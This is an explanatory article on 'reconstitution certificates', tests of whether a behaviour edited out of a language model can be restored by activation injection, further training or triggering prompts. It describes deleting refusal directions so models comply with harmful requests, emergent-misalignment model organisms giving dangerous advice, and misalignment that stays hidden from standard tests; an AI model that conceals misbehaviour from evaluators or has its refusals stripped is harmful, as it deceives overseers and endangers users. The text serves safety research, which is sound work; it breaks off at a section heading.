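# Reconstitution certificates: testing whether a removed behaviour can be put back into a language model

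## What it means to remove a behaviour and to certify it

A reconstitution certificate is a test for a language model edited to remove an unwanted behaviour. The tester tries to bring the behaviour back, measures how much effort that takes, and repeats the attempt on a copy of the model without the edit. If the edited copy takes more effort, the edit affected the behaviour itself. If both copies take the same effort, the behaviour was probably still there and the edit only kept it from showing.

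Developers cannot tell from a model's ordinary answers whether a behaviour has been removed or just hasn't been triggered. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat model, trained for study, that suggested expired medication to a user who felt bored. If a developer changed such a model's weights and then asked it a thousand questions, it might give a thousand harmless replies. Those replies could read the same whether the model had lost whatever produced the bad advice or still had all of it and the questions did not trigger it.

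This can happen even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or malicious in ways the user never asked for). When the researchers told the model to write its answers inside a Python template, the rate on the same questions was 25.0%.

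In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no amount of question-and-answer testing can distinguish a model that will stay well behaved after an update from one that will turn bad after a single training step on harmless data. They also built language models of the second kind, but had to train them deliberately to conceal something, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary editing leaves a hidden behaviour behind. It does mean that a tester who wants to know whether a hidden behaviour remains has to do something to the model besides question it.

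### The residual stream and its directions

Seeing what an edit deletes takes some picture of how a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes information along. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which fetches information from other tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which works on each token's vector alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result:

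$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing of its own and is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added since. What a layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless some layer cancels it. The last matrix in each part of a layer (the attention output matrix or the MLP "down-projection") produces the vector that the part adds. We call these the writer matrices, and there are two per layer, so 96 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

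A direction is a unit vector $d$ in this space, and its strength in a stream vector $h$ is the dot product $d^\top h$. Much research on the internals of language models relies on the hypothesis that many concepts and behaviours correspond to directions, so that the dot product rises when the concept or behaviour is present. The hypothesis has known exceptions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models represent in a circle. A direction normally combines many of the vector's 5,120 entries, because nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a single entry.

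The usual way to find a direction is a contrast of averages. The researcher collects one set of prompts $D^+$ that bring out the behaviour and another set $D^-$ that do not, records the stream at some layer for each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad d = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

What the two sets have in common tends to cancel, leaving a direction that points from "without" to "with". That direction also reflects any accidental difference between the sets, such as topic or length.

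*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which introduced the reconstitution certificate, used a contrast that controls for some of this. The model first writes an answer under a neutral instruction. It then reads that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as cautious. The answer is identical both times, so its content cannot explain the difference in the stream. From many such differences, Nadaf kept four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. This set is the carrier, the part of the stream that supposedly carries the behaviour. The contrast shows only that the stream encodes who is speaking, and an intervention is needed to test whether the model acts on that information.

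### Deleting a direction from the weights

The simplest intervention subtracts the stream's component along $d$ by replacing $h$ with $h - d(d^\top h)$, which makes the strength along $d$ zero. To remove several directions at once, the intervention replaces $h$ with $(I - UU^\top)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $U$ are the directions, at right angles to each other and each of length one.

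This can go into the weights permanently. A writer matrix $W$ turns some internal vector $z$ into the contribution $Wz$, and deleting the directions from that contribution gives $(I - UU^\top)Wz$. The first two factors do not depend on the input, so one can multiply them once and store the result. That is the projection edit:

$$W \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,W.$$

Here it is with a stream of only two entries. Let the behaviour's direction be $u = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1, and let the writer matrix be

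$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then

$$I - uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = (I - uu^\top)W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $z = (1, 0)$, the original matrix adds $(2, 1)$ to the stream, which has strength $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ along $u$. The edited matrix adds $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has strength $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Both contributions have the same part at right angles to $u$, which is why such edits often do little harm to anything else.

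Suppose an earlier layer had put $(1.8,\ 2.4)$ into the stream, with strength 3 along $u$. After the original writer, the stream is $(3.8,\ 3.4)$, with strength 5. After the edited writer, it is $(2.6,\ 1.8)$, with strength 3, because the edited matrix adds nothing along $u$ but leaves the earlier layer's contribution in place. Adding $2u = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ to the edited stream restores $(3.8,\ 3.4)$ exactly. Any later layers that the edit did not touch then receive the same input as before and process it in the same way.

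The choice of which matrices to edit matters a lot. If every matrix that writes to the stream is projected, including the one that makes the tokens' starting vectors, the direction can never appear. Nadaf edited six matrices, the two that write to the stream at each of the carrier's three layers, and points out that other layers can still write along the same directions.

### Refusal, a behaviour that one direction switches off and on

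The best-known behaviour that follows a direction is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the average activations on the two sets at every layer and at several token positions. For each model, they kept the candidate direction that best turned refusal on and off on held-out prompts.

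Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply when that direction was deleted everywhere in the stream. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a US president's heroin habit when asked for one. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga can be dangerous. Deletion shows that the direction is necessary for refusal, and addition shows that it is sufficient. Together they are much stronger evidence than the contrast alone.

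The deletion also works as a projection edit. After the edit, Qwen 7B fulfilled 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 7.0%. Llama-2 7B rose from zero to only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), but fulfilled 79.9% with no system prompt. The edited weights are the same in both runs, so a system prompt can hide most of an edit's effect. Results are similar in newer models. Glass and colleagues deleted or weakened refusal directions in five of them, and the average refusal rate fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

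Later work suggests that "a single direction" is too simple an account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper on multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, but deletion left several components of refusal in place. This last finding is a problem for claims of removal, because a behaviour produced by several components can survive the loss of one.

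### Emergent misalignment and model organisms

The certificate was first built for emergent misalignment rather than refusal. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes this in terms of personas, which are types of speaker that a model learns from its training text and can then imitate.

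To study a fault like this, researchers deliberately train a model to show it and call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. He et al. built two. One cheats on multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt contains a planted hint at a wrong answer. The other, fine-tuned on insecure code, gives harmful replies to many kinds of open-ended questions. This difference matters in practice because a developer who knows the first model's trigger can write training data that targets it, while the second model has no trigger to target.

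In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the model organisms that Nadaf used by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The 32-billion-parameter versions gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the insecure-code model. Under 1% of their answers were incoherent, compared with 33% for the insecure-code model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models of the same three kinds gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

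People still disagree about how broad the fault is. One reader told Turner and Soligo that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a short step, since both are bad advice, and that the longer step from code to conversation gives weak effects. Turner and Soligo replied that they count domains by subject matter. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues got 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

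Nadaf claims that the fault runs through something the model already had before the bad training. Adding the carrier to the stream of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no bad training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Deleting the carrier from the stream throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also report a direction that causes the fault in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. However, transplanting it into a related model gave only 2.83% misaligned answers, and whether training used the direction at all depended on the training method.

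The case is weaker than the one for refusal in one respect. Nadaf deleted the carrier from the residual stream of a fully trained model organism, and this removed only 36% of the misalignment.

If the carrier is there before any bad training, one might hope to cut it out of the original weights, and Nadaf tested this edit. The unedited Qwen showed no misalignment in its ordinary answers (none in 400 samples), so the edit was meant to remove a disposition that something else could switch on.

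### Removal and suppression

Nobody can yet inspect a large network well enough to confirm that the machinery behind a behaviour is gone, so "removed" cannot be tested in that sense. Asking whether the behaviour can ever come back doesn't help either, because the answer would always be yes. Glass and colleagues note that someone with full access to a model's weights can easily train away all its safety behaviour. The same person could presumably also train in a bad behaviour that the model never had.

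Nadaf's way round this is to ask about the price. Write $C(M)$ for the smallest effort that brings the behaviour back in model $M$. Call the model with the edit the defended model and the same model without it the undefended model. Then

$$\text{removal: } C(\text{defended}) > C(\text{undefended}), \qquad \text{suppression: } C(\text{defended}) = C(\text{undefended}),$$

with "equal" meaning equal as far as the test can resolve. In Nadaf's test the two costs came out the same, so by this definition the edit was a suppression.

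On this definition, removal is a matter of degree. An edit that doubles the effort needed to restore a behaviour has removed less than one that multiplies it by a hundred. The definition also doesn't specify what kind of effort $C$ measures. A behaviour can return by at least three routes.

**Injection** adds a direction to the stream while the model runs, as in the last step of the two-dimensional example. The tester measures how much intervention this takes by the dose, which is the scaled size of what is added. Injection needs access to the model's internals but no training. Nadaf's certificate uses this route.

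**Further training** changes the weights again, often with no hostile intent, since people routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes. Glass and colleagues trained their five models with refusal deleted on a general instruction dataset in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. The average refusal rate rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, so the models were refusing by some other means.

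**A triggering prompt** takes the least effort, and any user can try one. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, roughly as a developer would to repair them. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code data.

An edit can be a removal by one of these routes and a suppression by another. In the refusal experiment, the behaviour came back even though the deleted direction stayed deleted, so someone who had checked only the weights would have called the edit intact. The claim that a behaviour has been removed therefore cannot be checked unless it specifies the route.

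### What a complete claim has to name

To be checkable, a claim that a behaviour has been removed must state the route used to try to restore it, the budget (how much effort the tester was prepared to put in), the threshold at which the behaviour counts as restored, and the undefended model used for comparison. Only one of the three studies below set out to issue a certificate, so the gaps in the other two are not failings, but comparing all three shows what each item means in practice.

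| Study | Route | Budget | Threshold for "restored" | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | injection along the carrier | doses up to 0.30 | margin 4 nats above the model's own value at dose zero | unedited Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Glass and colleagues | further training | 1,024 steps on one instruction dataset | none set; refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts | the same five models without the edit |
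| Dubiński and colleagues | triggering prompt | one system prompt asking for a Python template | none set; share of misaligned answers to eight questions | models trained on insecure code alone |

The margin in the first row is the log-probability the model gives to a fixed bad answer minus the log-probability it gives to a fixed good answer to the same prompt. Nats are the units of natural logarithms. Nadaf's threshold therefore applies to the relative probability of two prepared answers, and the test did not sample any answers from the model.

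The budget matters because a failure to restore the behaviour may only mean that the tester stopped early. The certificate also has to state which questions the threshold applies to, because the same model organism can score 20% or 6% depending on the questions, as Betley's did, and "restored" could mean either.

The undefended model is the easiest item to get wrong. Suppose it is a model organism that already misbehaves whenever it is asked something. Restoring the behaviour then takes no push at all, so any edit with a visible effect will pass as a removal. Nadaf avoids this problem because the unedited Qwen starts out well behaved and also needs a push to misbehave. When the model being edited is already misaligned, it might be fairer to compare it with the model from before the fault was trained in, or to set a threshold for the rise in misbehaviour from each model's own starting point.

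Even with all four items in place, the certificate only measures what happened at the doses and on the prompts that somebody tried. There may be an easier way to restore the behaviour that nobody has tried. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee a fact to whoever checks it, as certificates in computer science often do, although some methods in this area do come with proofs.

The term "reconstitution certificate" comes from one paper, published in July 2026, which Nadaf wrote alone and without an institutional affiliation. Nadaf made every measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and warns that nothing in the paper is established for other models, sizes or training methods. The term does not appear to have spread since. Measuring what it takes to bring a behaviour back is more common than the term, and most of the evidence on further training and on prompts comes from researchers who never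 use the word "certificate".

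## Setting up a re-insertion test

A re-insertion test measures how much injection it takes to restore a behaviour. Nadaf's version uses 75 prompts with two prepared answers each, five doses, and five combinations of model and direction, for a total of at most 3,750 readings of a prepared answer. Most of the work and most of the possible mistakes are in the preparation. Some mistakes make a suppressed behaviour look removed, and others make a removed behaviour look suppressed.

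### Extracting the carrier

The carrier comes from the unedited model, which reads one answer after a reckless and after a cautious description of its writer. In Nadaf's procedure, the neutral system prompt under which the model first writes that answer asks for a direct and concise reply and describes no speaker. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the answer is the same on every run. During the two readings, the tester supplies the answer's tokens instead of letting the model write its own, which is called teacher forcing. At each layer $\ell$, the tester averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens and subtracts one average from the other. For prompt pair $p$ this gives

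$$\delta_{p,\ell} = \bar{h}^{+}_{p,\ell} - \bar{h}^{-}_{p,\ell}.$$

If the two answers differed, injecting the resulting direction might raise the margin just by making reckless words more likely. To rule this out, Nadaf computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the answer's tokens on each reading and requires the two hashes to match. The system prompts still differ in wording and length, which no check on the answer can fix.

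Using a single pair of descriptions is also risky because the direction might reflect one phrase. Nadaf uses 12 pairs of similar length in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). An earlier version of a writing-style contrast, included for comparison, reused one formal-versus-casual pair in every domain. The result was close to a single direction and nearly the same across domains, which made style look more uniform than it was.

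The tester then stacks the differences into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they are largest. Nadaf keeps the top four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, sets the sign of each so that it points toward misbehaviour, and saves them to a file. Every later step reads that file, because recomputing the directions along the way could mean comparing two models on slightly different carriers.

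A carrier found this way can include more than the tester wanted. Nadaf's carrier has an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction for the model's default assistant character, so pushing along it may partly push the model out of its assistant role. In the experiment that deleted the carrier throughout a harmful fine-tune, removing this overlap first did not change the result. The certificate leaves the overlap in, so anyone who wants to attribute its result to recklessness in particular would have to repeat the test without it.

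### Building the defended model

Nadaf uses the projection edit, $W \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)W$, with a basis $U$ that combines all three layers. To build $U$, Nadaf puts the four directions from each layer side by side, makes them orthonormal and removes any near-duplicates. The final basis has 12 columns. The edit removes all 12 directions from each of the six writer matrices, so the matrices at layer 18 also lose the directions found at layers 24 and 30. This makes sense because whatever layer 18 writes can still be in the residual stream at layer 30.

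In code, computing $W - U(U^\top W)$ gives the same result without building the projector, a matrix with 26 million entries. The edit removes well under 1% of the six matrices' combined magnitude, as expected when deleting 12 of 5,120 directions.

Nadaf edited the untouched, well-behaved Qwen, not one of the misaligned models, so the certificate doesn't test a repair. A repair is a different problem because harmful training has already changed the weights, and those changes may work by other routes. In a separate experiment closer to a repair, Nadaf projected the carrier out of the weight changes that had produced three model organisms. This removed about 0.3% of each change and lowered the average margin by 0.03 to 0.15 nats, while the harmful training had raised it by about 30 nats. A developer who wants to certify a repair therefore has to run the test on the repaired model and choose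 a new undefended model for the comparison.

### Checking the edit for damage

Before injecting anything, the tester should check whether the edit damaged the model. A damaged model may respond weakly to every injection. It would then need a larger dose than the undefended model, and the tester would mistake the damage for removal of the behaviour.

Nadaf's check is perplexity on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

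$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

The defended model's perplexity was 17.3, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Nadaf gives no figure for the undefended model on the same text. Perplexity depends heavily on the text, so 17.3 alone shows only that the edit did not break the model. If the undefended model had scored 17.2, the edit would have barely affected its predictions. If it had scored 12, tokens would have become 0.37 nats harder to predict on average, which is a lot. Nadaf meant the check to catch a jump in perplexity, which requires knowing the starting value. Running the undefended model on the same text would provide that value and take very little compute.

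Perplexity can also miss the loss of a single ability. An edit might leave ordinary prediction intact but stop the model from writing a convincing villain in a story. Nadaf tested other interventions for this kind of loss, using 120 prompts that call for villains' dialogue, explanations of malware and similar text. The certificate's damage check did not include these prompts, though they would suit it well.

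### Injecting the carrier

At each of the three layers, and at every token position, the injection changes the stream by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s_\ell\, \hat{u}_\ell.$$

Here $\hat{u}_\ell$ is the carrier's leading direction at layer $\ell$, $s_\ell$ is the typical length of a stream vector at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the dose. Nadaf takes $s_\ell$ to be the median length over a pool of neutral prompts. Stream vectors differ greatly in length between layers 18, 24 and 30, so adding a vector of fixed length would disturb some layers much more than others. Scaling by $s_\ell$ means that a dose of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical stream vector at each layer. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* similarly fixes the strength at 0.4 times the median length. Equal doses are still not equivalent across studies, because one direction can have a much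 stronger effect than another at the same length.

The tester should compute $s_\ell$ once and use it for both models. If the edit changed the typical length of the stream, recomputing $s_\ell$ afterwards would make the same $\alpha$ produce pushes of different sizes in the two models.

As in the two-dimensional example, the edit cannot block the injected vector. Both models therefore receive the same injection, and any difference in the outcome comes from how the rest of the network responds. The injections also accumulate across the three layers.

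Nadaf injects only the leading direction at each layer, although the edit deleted a 12-dimensional subspace. If the behaviour comes back, then part of what the edit deleted is enough to restore it. A negative result would have been less conclusive, because the tester would still have had to try the remaining directions before calling the edit a removal.

The doses are 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30. Because they rise in steps of 0.075, the test can give the same result for two models even if the doses needed to restore the behaviour differ by less than that.

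A re-insertion test is misleading if the injection never happens. The code that changes the stream is usually a hook, a small function that runs whenever the layer it is attached to runs. A hook attached to the wrong place may never run and may raise no error. The margin then stays the same at every dose, so the edit looks like a perfect removal. Nadaf's code confirms that the hooks fired at every layer and dose. A stricter check would record the stream before and after each hook and confirm that it moved by $\alpha s_\ell$.

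### Reading the margin

At each dose, the tester measures how far the model has moved toward the bad behaviour. For prompt $q_i$ with a fixed bad answer $a_i^+$ and a fixed good answer $a_i^-$, the margin is

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i), \qquad \log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The tester adds up the model's log-probabilities for the tokens of each prepared answer. Suppose the bad answer scores −150 and the good one −110, so the margin (bad minus good) is −40. If a dose changes the scores to −135 and −120, the margin rises by 25 nats to −15, although the model still gives the good answer a far higher probability.

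Unedited Qwen had an average margin of −79 nats over the 195 answer pairs that Nadaf prepared, with individual values from −328 to 133. The margin already favoured the bad answer on a few pairs. Because the values vary so widely, the level of the margin means little, so the test measures how far each prompt's margin rises from its value at dose zero. This is more sensitive than counting bad answers, since a small dose could shift the unedited model's margins considerably before it gave any bad answers.

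The two answers should be of similar length, because every token adds a negative number to the sum and a longer answer therefore scores lower whatever it contains. At one nat per token, 50 extra tokens lower the score by 50 nats. Nadaf first required the answers to be within 16 tokens of each other, then within 32, but these limits excluded the worst of the clearly misaligned answers, which tend to be long. The final limit was 96 tokens.

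That is loose, because a difference in length between the good and bad answers can distort the result. The answers are the same at every dose, so a fixed effect of length cancels when the tester subtracts the value at dose zero. But if the injection makes all text harder for the model to predict, the longer answers lose more in total, and that effect does not cancel. A loss of 0.05 nats per token over 96 extra tokens comes to 4.8 nats, and Nadaf counts a rise of 4 nats as the return of the behaviour. This error would tend to hide a return if the bad answers are longer, and to produce a false one if the good answers are longer.

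For each prompt, Nadaf sampled 32 answers from each of three model organisms, and a judge model scored all 96 for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. Each candidate pair had a bad answer that scored below 30 for alignment and a good one that scored at least 50, and both needed at least 50 for coherence. Among the pairs within the length limit, Nadaf chose the one with the largest gap in alignment scores. The chosen bad answers averaged 10 for alignment and the good ones averaged 91.

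Taking both answers from the same pool matters because, if the good answers had come from unedited Qwen, the margin would partly have measured whether a text sounds like Qwen. Any change in style could then have shifted the margin.

The drawback is that the prompts are ones on which these organisms misbehave. Nadaf dropped three categories of prompt after the organisms gave no sufficiently bad answers to them in a pilot. About a quarter of the certificate's 75 distinct prompts concern vulnerable users or medical advice. A rise in the margin therefore shows movement toward the kinds of misbehaviour that these three organisms display. The certificate uses one pair per prompt, but 30 of the prompts are versions of six questions, so the 75 prompts provide less independent evidence than 75 unrelated ones would.

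The tester must sum over only the answer's tokens, which requires knowing where the prompt ends. Appending an answer can change how the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides the end of the prompt, which makes the sum wrong without producing an error message. Nadaf checks for this before reading each pair.

### The arms and the mistakes they catch

Injecting the carrier into the defended model produces one curve of margin against dose. That curve has several possible explanations, so the test needs other arms (combinations of model and injected direction) to tell them apart.

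| Model | Injected direction | Wrong conclusion that the arm prevents |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | original carrier | the edit raised the cost, when the unedited model needs the same dose |
| defended | original carrier | the behaviour is gone, when it only fails to show at dose zero |
| defended | carrier re-extracted from the defended model | the behaviour is gone, when it has moved to a new direction |
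| undefended | re-extracted carrier | the behaviour is gone, when the re-extraction found only noise |
| defended | random direction of matched size | the behaviour came back, when any disturbance would have raised the margin |

Nadaf also read the defended model's margin with a triggering prompt and no injection, which tests a different route.

The re-extraction arm tests whether the behaviour depends on a different direction after the edit. If it does, injecting the old carrier might achieve little, and the tester would wrongly report a removal. Nadaf therefore repeats the whole extraction on the defended model and injects the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a related effect in which a model's verdict came to depend on other directions once the researchers suppressed the core ones. Some of those other directions had counted against the verdict before the suppression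 but counted for it afterwards.

Re-extraction can also fail, because a singular value decomposition always returns a leading direction, even from random numbers. Injecting a meaningless direction would have no effect, which would look like removal. Nadaf therefore accepts the re-extracted carrier only if it passes two checks. At all three layers, the differences must be concentrated in fewer directions than they would be in random matrices of the same shape. The direction must also raise the margin when injected into the undefended model, which is known to respond to the original carrier.

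The decomposition also does not determine the sign of a direction. A vector with the wrong sign would push the model toward caution, and the margin would fall as the dose rose. Nadaf fixes the sign by requiring a non-negative dot product with the average difference between the reckless and cautious readings.

Re-extraction relies on a contrast between speakers, so even when it succeeds, it finds only directions that distinguish a reckless writer from a cautious one. If the behaviour had moved to a direction that doesn't, this arm would probably miss it.

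The test needs a random arm because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. Drake and Eberstadt got 2.83% misaligned answers when they transplanted their persona direction and about 1.1% with random directions, so more than a third of the raw rate would have appeared without the persona direction.

In Nadaf's certificate, the random direction hardly moved the margin. But in a separate check of whether the carrier was active, a random direction lowered the margin by 28 nats per unit of dose, while the carrier raised it by 78. Evidently, either random directions differ in their effect or the effect depends on the setup. The certificate used only one random direction, and using ten would have given a much better estimate of how much the margin moves by chance.

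The test lacks a useful arm, one using a model from which Nadaf had cut 12 random directions. Any edit might change how strongly a model responds to a push. Without this placebo edit, a difference between the defended and undefended curves could come from losing the carrier or from editing the weights at all.

### How far to raise the dose

The dose needs a ceiling because a strong enough injection destroys the model's ability to write. Past that point, the model's preference for one fluent answer over another no longer means much. Nadaf stopped at 0.30, a constant set in the configuration rather than derived from a measurement of when the models lose coherence.

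The best evidence that the 0.30 ceiling is about right comes from another experiment in the same paper. Nadaf injected the carrier into unedited Qwen and sampled 700 answers at each dose. The judge rated every answer coherent at doses up to 0.25, and 98.1% coherent at 0.30. At the next dose, 0.50, only 4.7% were coherent.

The paper's other measure, entropy, gives a very different limit. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. It rose from 0.94 with no injection to 1.93 at the largest dose, and crossed the paper's coherence threshold at a dose of 0.10. If 0.10 is the correct limit, only two of the certificate's five doses (0 and 0.075) fall within the coherent range. The onset dose, which is the smallest tested dose that raises the margin at least 4 nats above its value at dose zero, lies outside that range, because Nadaf reports 0.15 for both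 models. The disagreement is harder to dismiss because the certificate's description of its coherence measure refers to entropy, not the judge's scores.

The two measures may both be accurate. A model's next-token distribution can become flatter while its sentences stay readable, and the judge's threshold is only 50 out of 100. But the margin is computed from next-token probabilities, so a flatter distribution could directly shrink the model's measured preference for the good answer. Because the average margin starts far below zero, this would tend to raise it, even if the model had not become more inclined to misbehave.

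The random arm only partly rules this out, because random directions disturb the model less than the carrier does. At a dose of 0.50, 86.9% of answers were still coherent with a random direction, but only 4.7% were with the carrier. The sampled answers are better evidence. On unedited Qwen, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20 and 19.8% at 0.25, and the judge rated all of them coherent. The push therefore produces misbehaviour in the undefended model, though hardly any at the reported onset dose. Nobody sampled answers from the defended model, so its coherence at these doses is unknown.

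A tester repeating the setup could avoid most of this by sampling a few hundred answers from both models at each dose before looking at any margins. The ceiling would then be the highest dose at which both models still write coherently. If the entropy limit of 0.10 turned out to be right, the doses would have to be much closer together, perhaps 0.02 apart, to leave enough points for a comparison.

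## What a successful re-insertion does and does not show

Nadaf's defended and undefended models had the same onset dose, 0.15. The defended model's margin rose slightly faster, at 1.21 times the undefended model's rate per unit of dose (the slope ratio). Nadaf concludes that the edit only suppressed the behaviour. That may well be true, but the test would probably have produced the same result for almost any edit of this kind, because the injection bypasses the part of the model that the edit changed.

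### The injection goes around the edit

The following argument is an inference from the method, not a claim Nadaf makes. As in the two-dimensional example, the edit limits what the writers add but cannot block a vector added from outside, and later layers still read that vector as they did before the edit.

A linear model makes this exact. Suppose every layer computes

$$h' = h + WRh,$$

where $R$ reads the stream and $W$ writes the result back, and suppose the margin is a weighted sum $g^\top h$ of the final stream's entries. The edit replaces $W$ with $(I - UU^\top)W$ at layers 18, 24 and 30.

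It matters where in the layer the injection enters. Nadaf's hooks act on the output of a whole layer, after both of its writers have made their contributions. Take the injection at layer 30 alone, and let $J$ be the combined effect of all the layers after it. In either model,

$$\mathcal{M}(\alpha) = g^\top J\,(h_{30} + \alpha s_{30}\hat{u}_{30}), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{M}}{d\alpha} = s_{30}\, g^\top J \hat{u}_{30}.$$

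The edit changes $h_{30}$, which does not appear in the slope. The edit does not change $J$, because all six edited matrices come before $h_{30}$. The two slopes are therefore identical, and would be even if the edit had set all six matrices to zero.

The onset dose has the same problem, because each model's threshold is 4 nats above its own margin at dose zero. In the linear model, an edit could lower the starting margin by 20 nats without changing the onset dose. Nadaf measures from each model's own starting margin because no model came to prefer the bad answers outright at any tested dose, so a threshold requiring that preference could not distinguish the models. But a lower starting margin arguably makes a behaviour harder to restore. The test could account for this by requiring both models to reach the same margin, such as 4 nats above the undefended model's starting value.

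The injections at layers 18 and 24 do pass edited writers on their way up. The injected vector itself still travels along the stream unchanged. The edit deletes only what the later writers would have added along the carrier in response to it. Suppose layers 24 and 30 each respond to a carrier strength $c$ by adding $rc$, the three injections are equal in size, and no other layer responds. Per unit of injection, the carrier strength after layer 30 then rises by

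$$\text{undefended: } (1+r)^2 + (1+r) + 1, \qquad \text{defended: } 3.$$

If $r = 0.1$, the undefended figure is 3.31 and the slope ratio is 0.91. If $r = -0.1$, the figure is 2.71 and the ratio is 1.11. The slope therefore falls only if the edited layers had been amplifying the carrier. Halving the slope would require each of the two layers to have added 79% of the strength that reached it. An edit of this kind fails almost by construction unless the amplification was that strong.

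Real transformers are nonlinear, so the edit can make later layers respond more or less strongly to the injection by changing the state in which they receive it. The slopes can therefore differ, but nonlinearity gives no particular reason to expect the defended model's slope to be lower.

The successful re-insertion shows that the later layers still turn the carrier into a preference for bad answers. This matters to anyone releasing the weights, since a user could inject the carrier too. The re-insertion does not show whether the edited model can still produce the carrier by itself.

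### Why the carrier was still there

Re-extraction comes closer to answering that question. When Nadaf searched the defended model for the carrier again, about 97% of what the search found lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Most of it may have been there all along, although Nadaf describes the carrier as having "re-formed" there. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 writer matrices. Up to and including layer 18, it had changed only that layer's own two, so whatever the earlier layers had written along the carrier was still in the stream.

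The 97% share also reflects only where the search's directions point, not the size of the difference, because the search returns directions of length one. If the edit had removed nine-tenths of the difference between the reckless and cautious readings, the remaining tenth could still point the same way and give the same 97%. A tester could check this by comparing the size of the difference along the carrier, $\lVert U^\top \delta \rVert$, before and after the edit. This would take almost no extra computation, since the extraction already computes $\delta$ for both models.

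A more thorough edit would project the carrier out of every matrix that writes to the stream, so re-extraction would have to find something else. Even this edit might fail the injection test, because the injected vector would still pass along the stream to layers that can read it.

### Compensation, and the misalignment that deletion leaves

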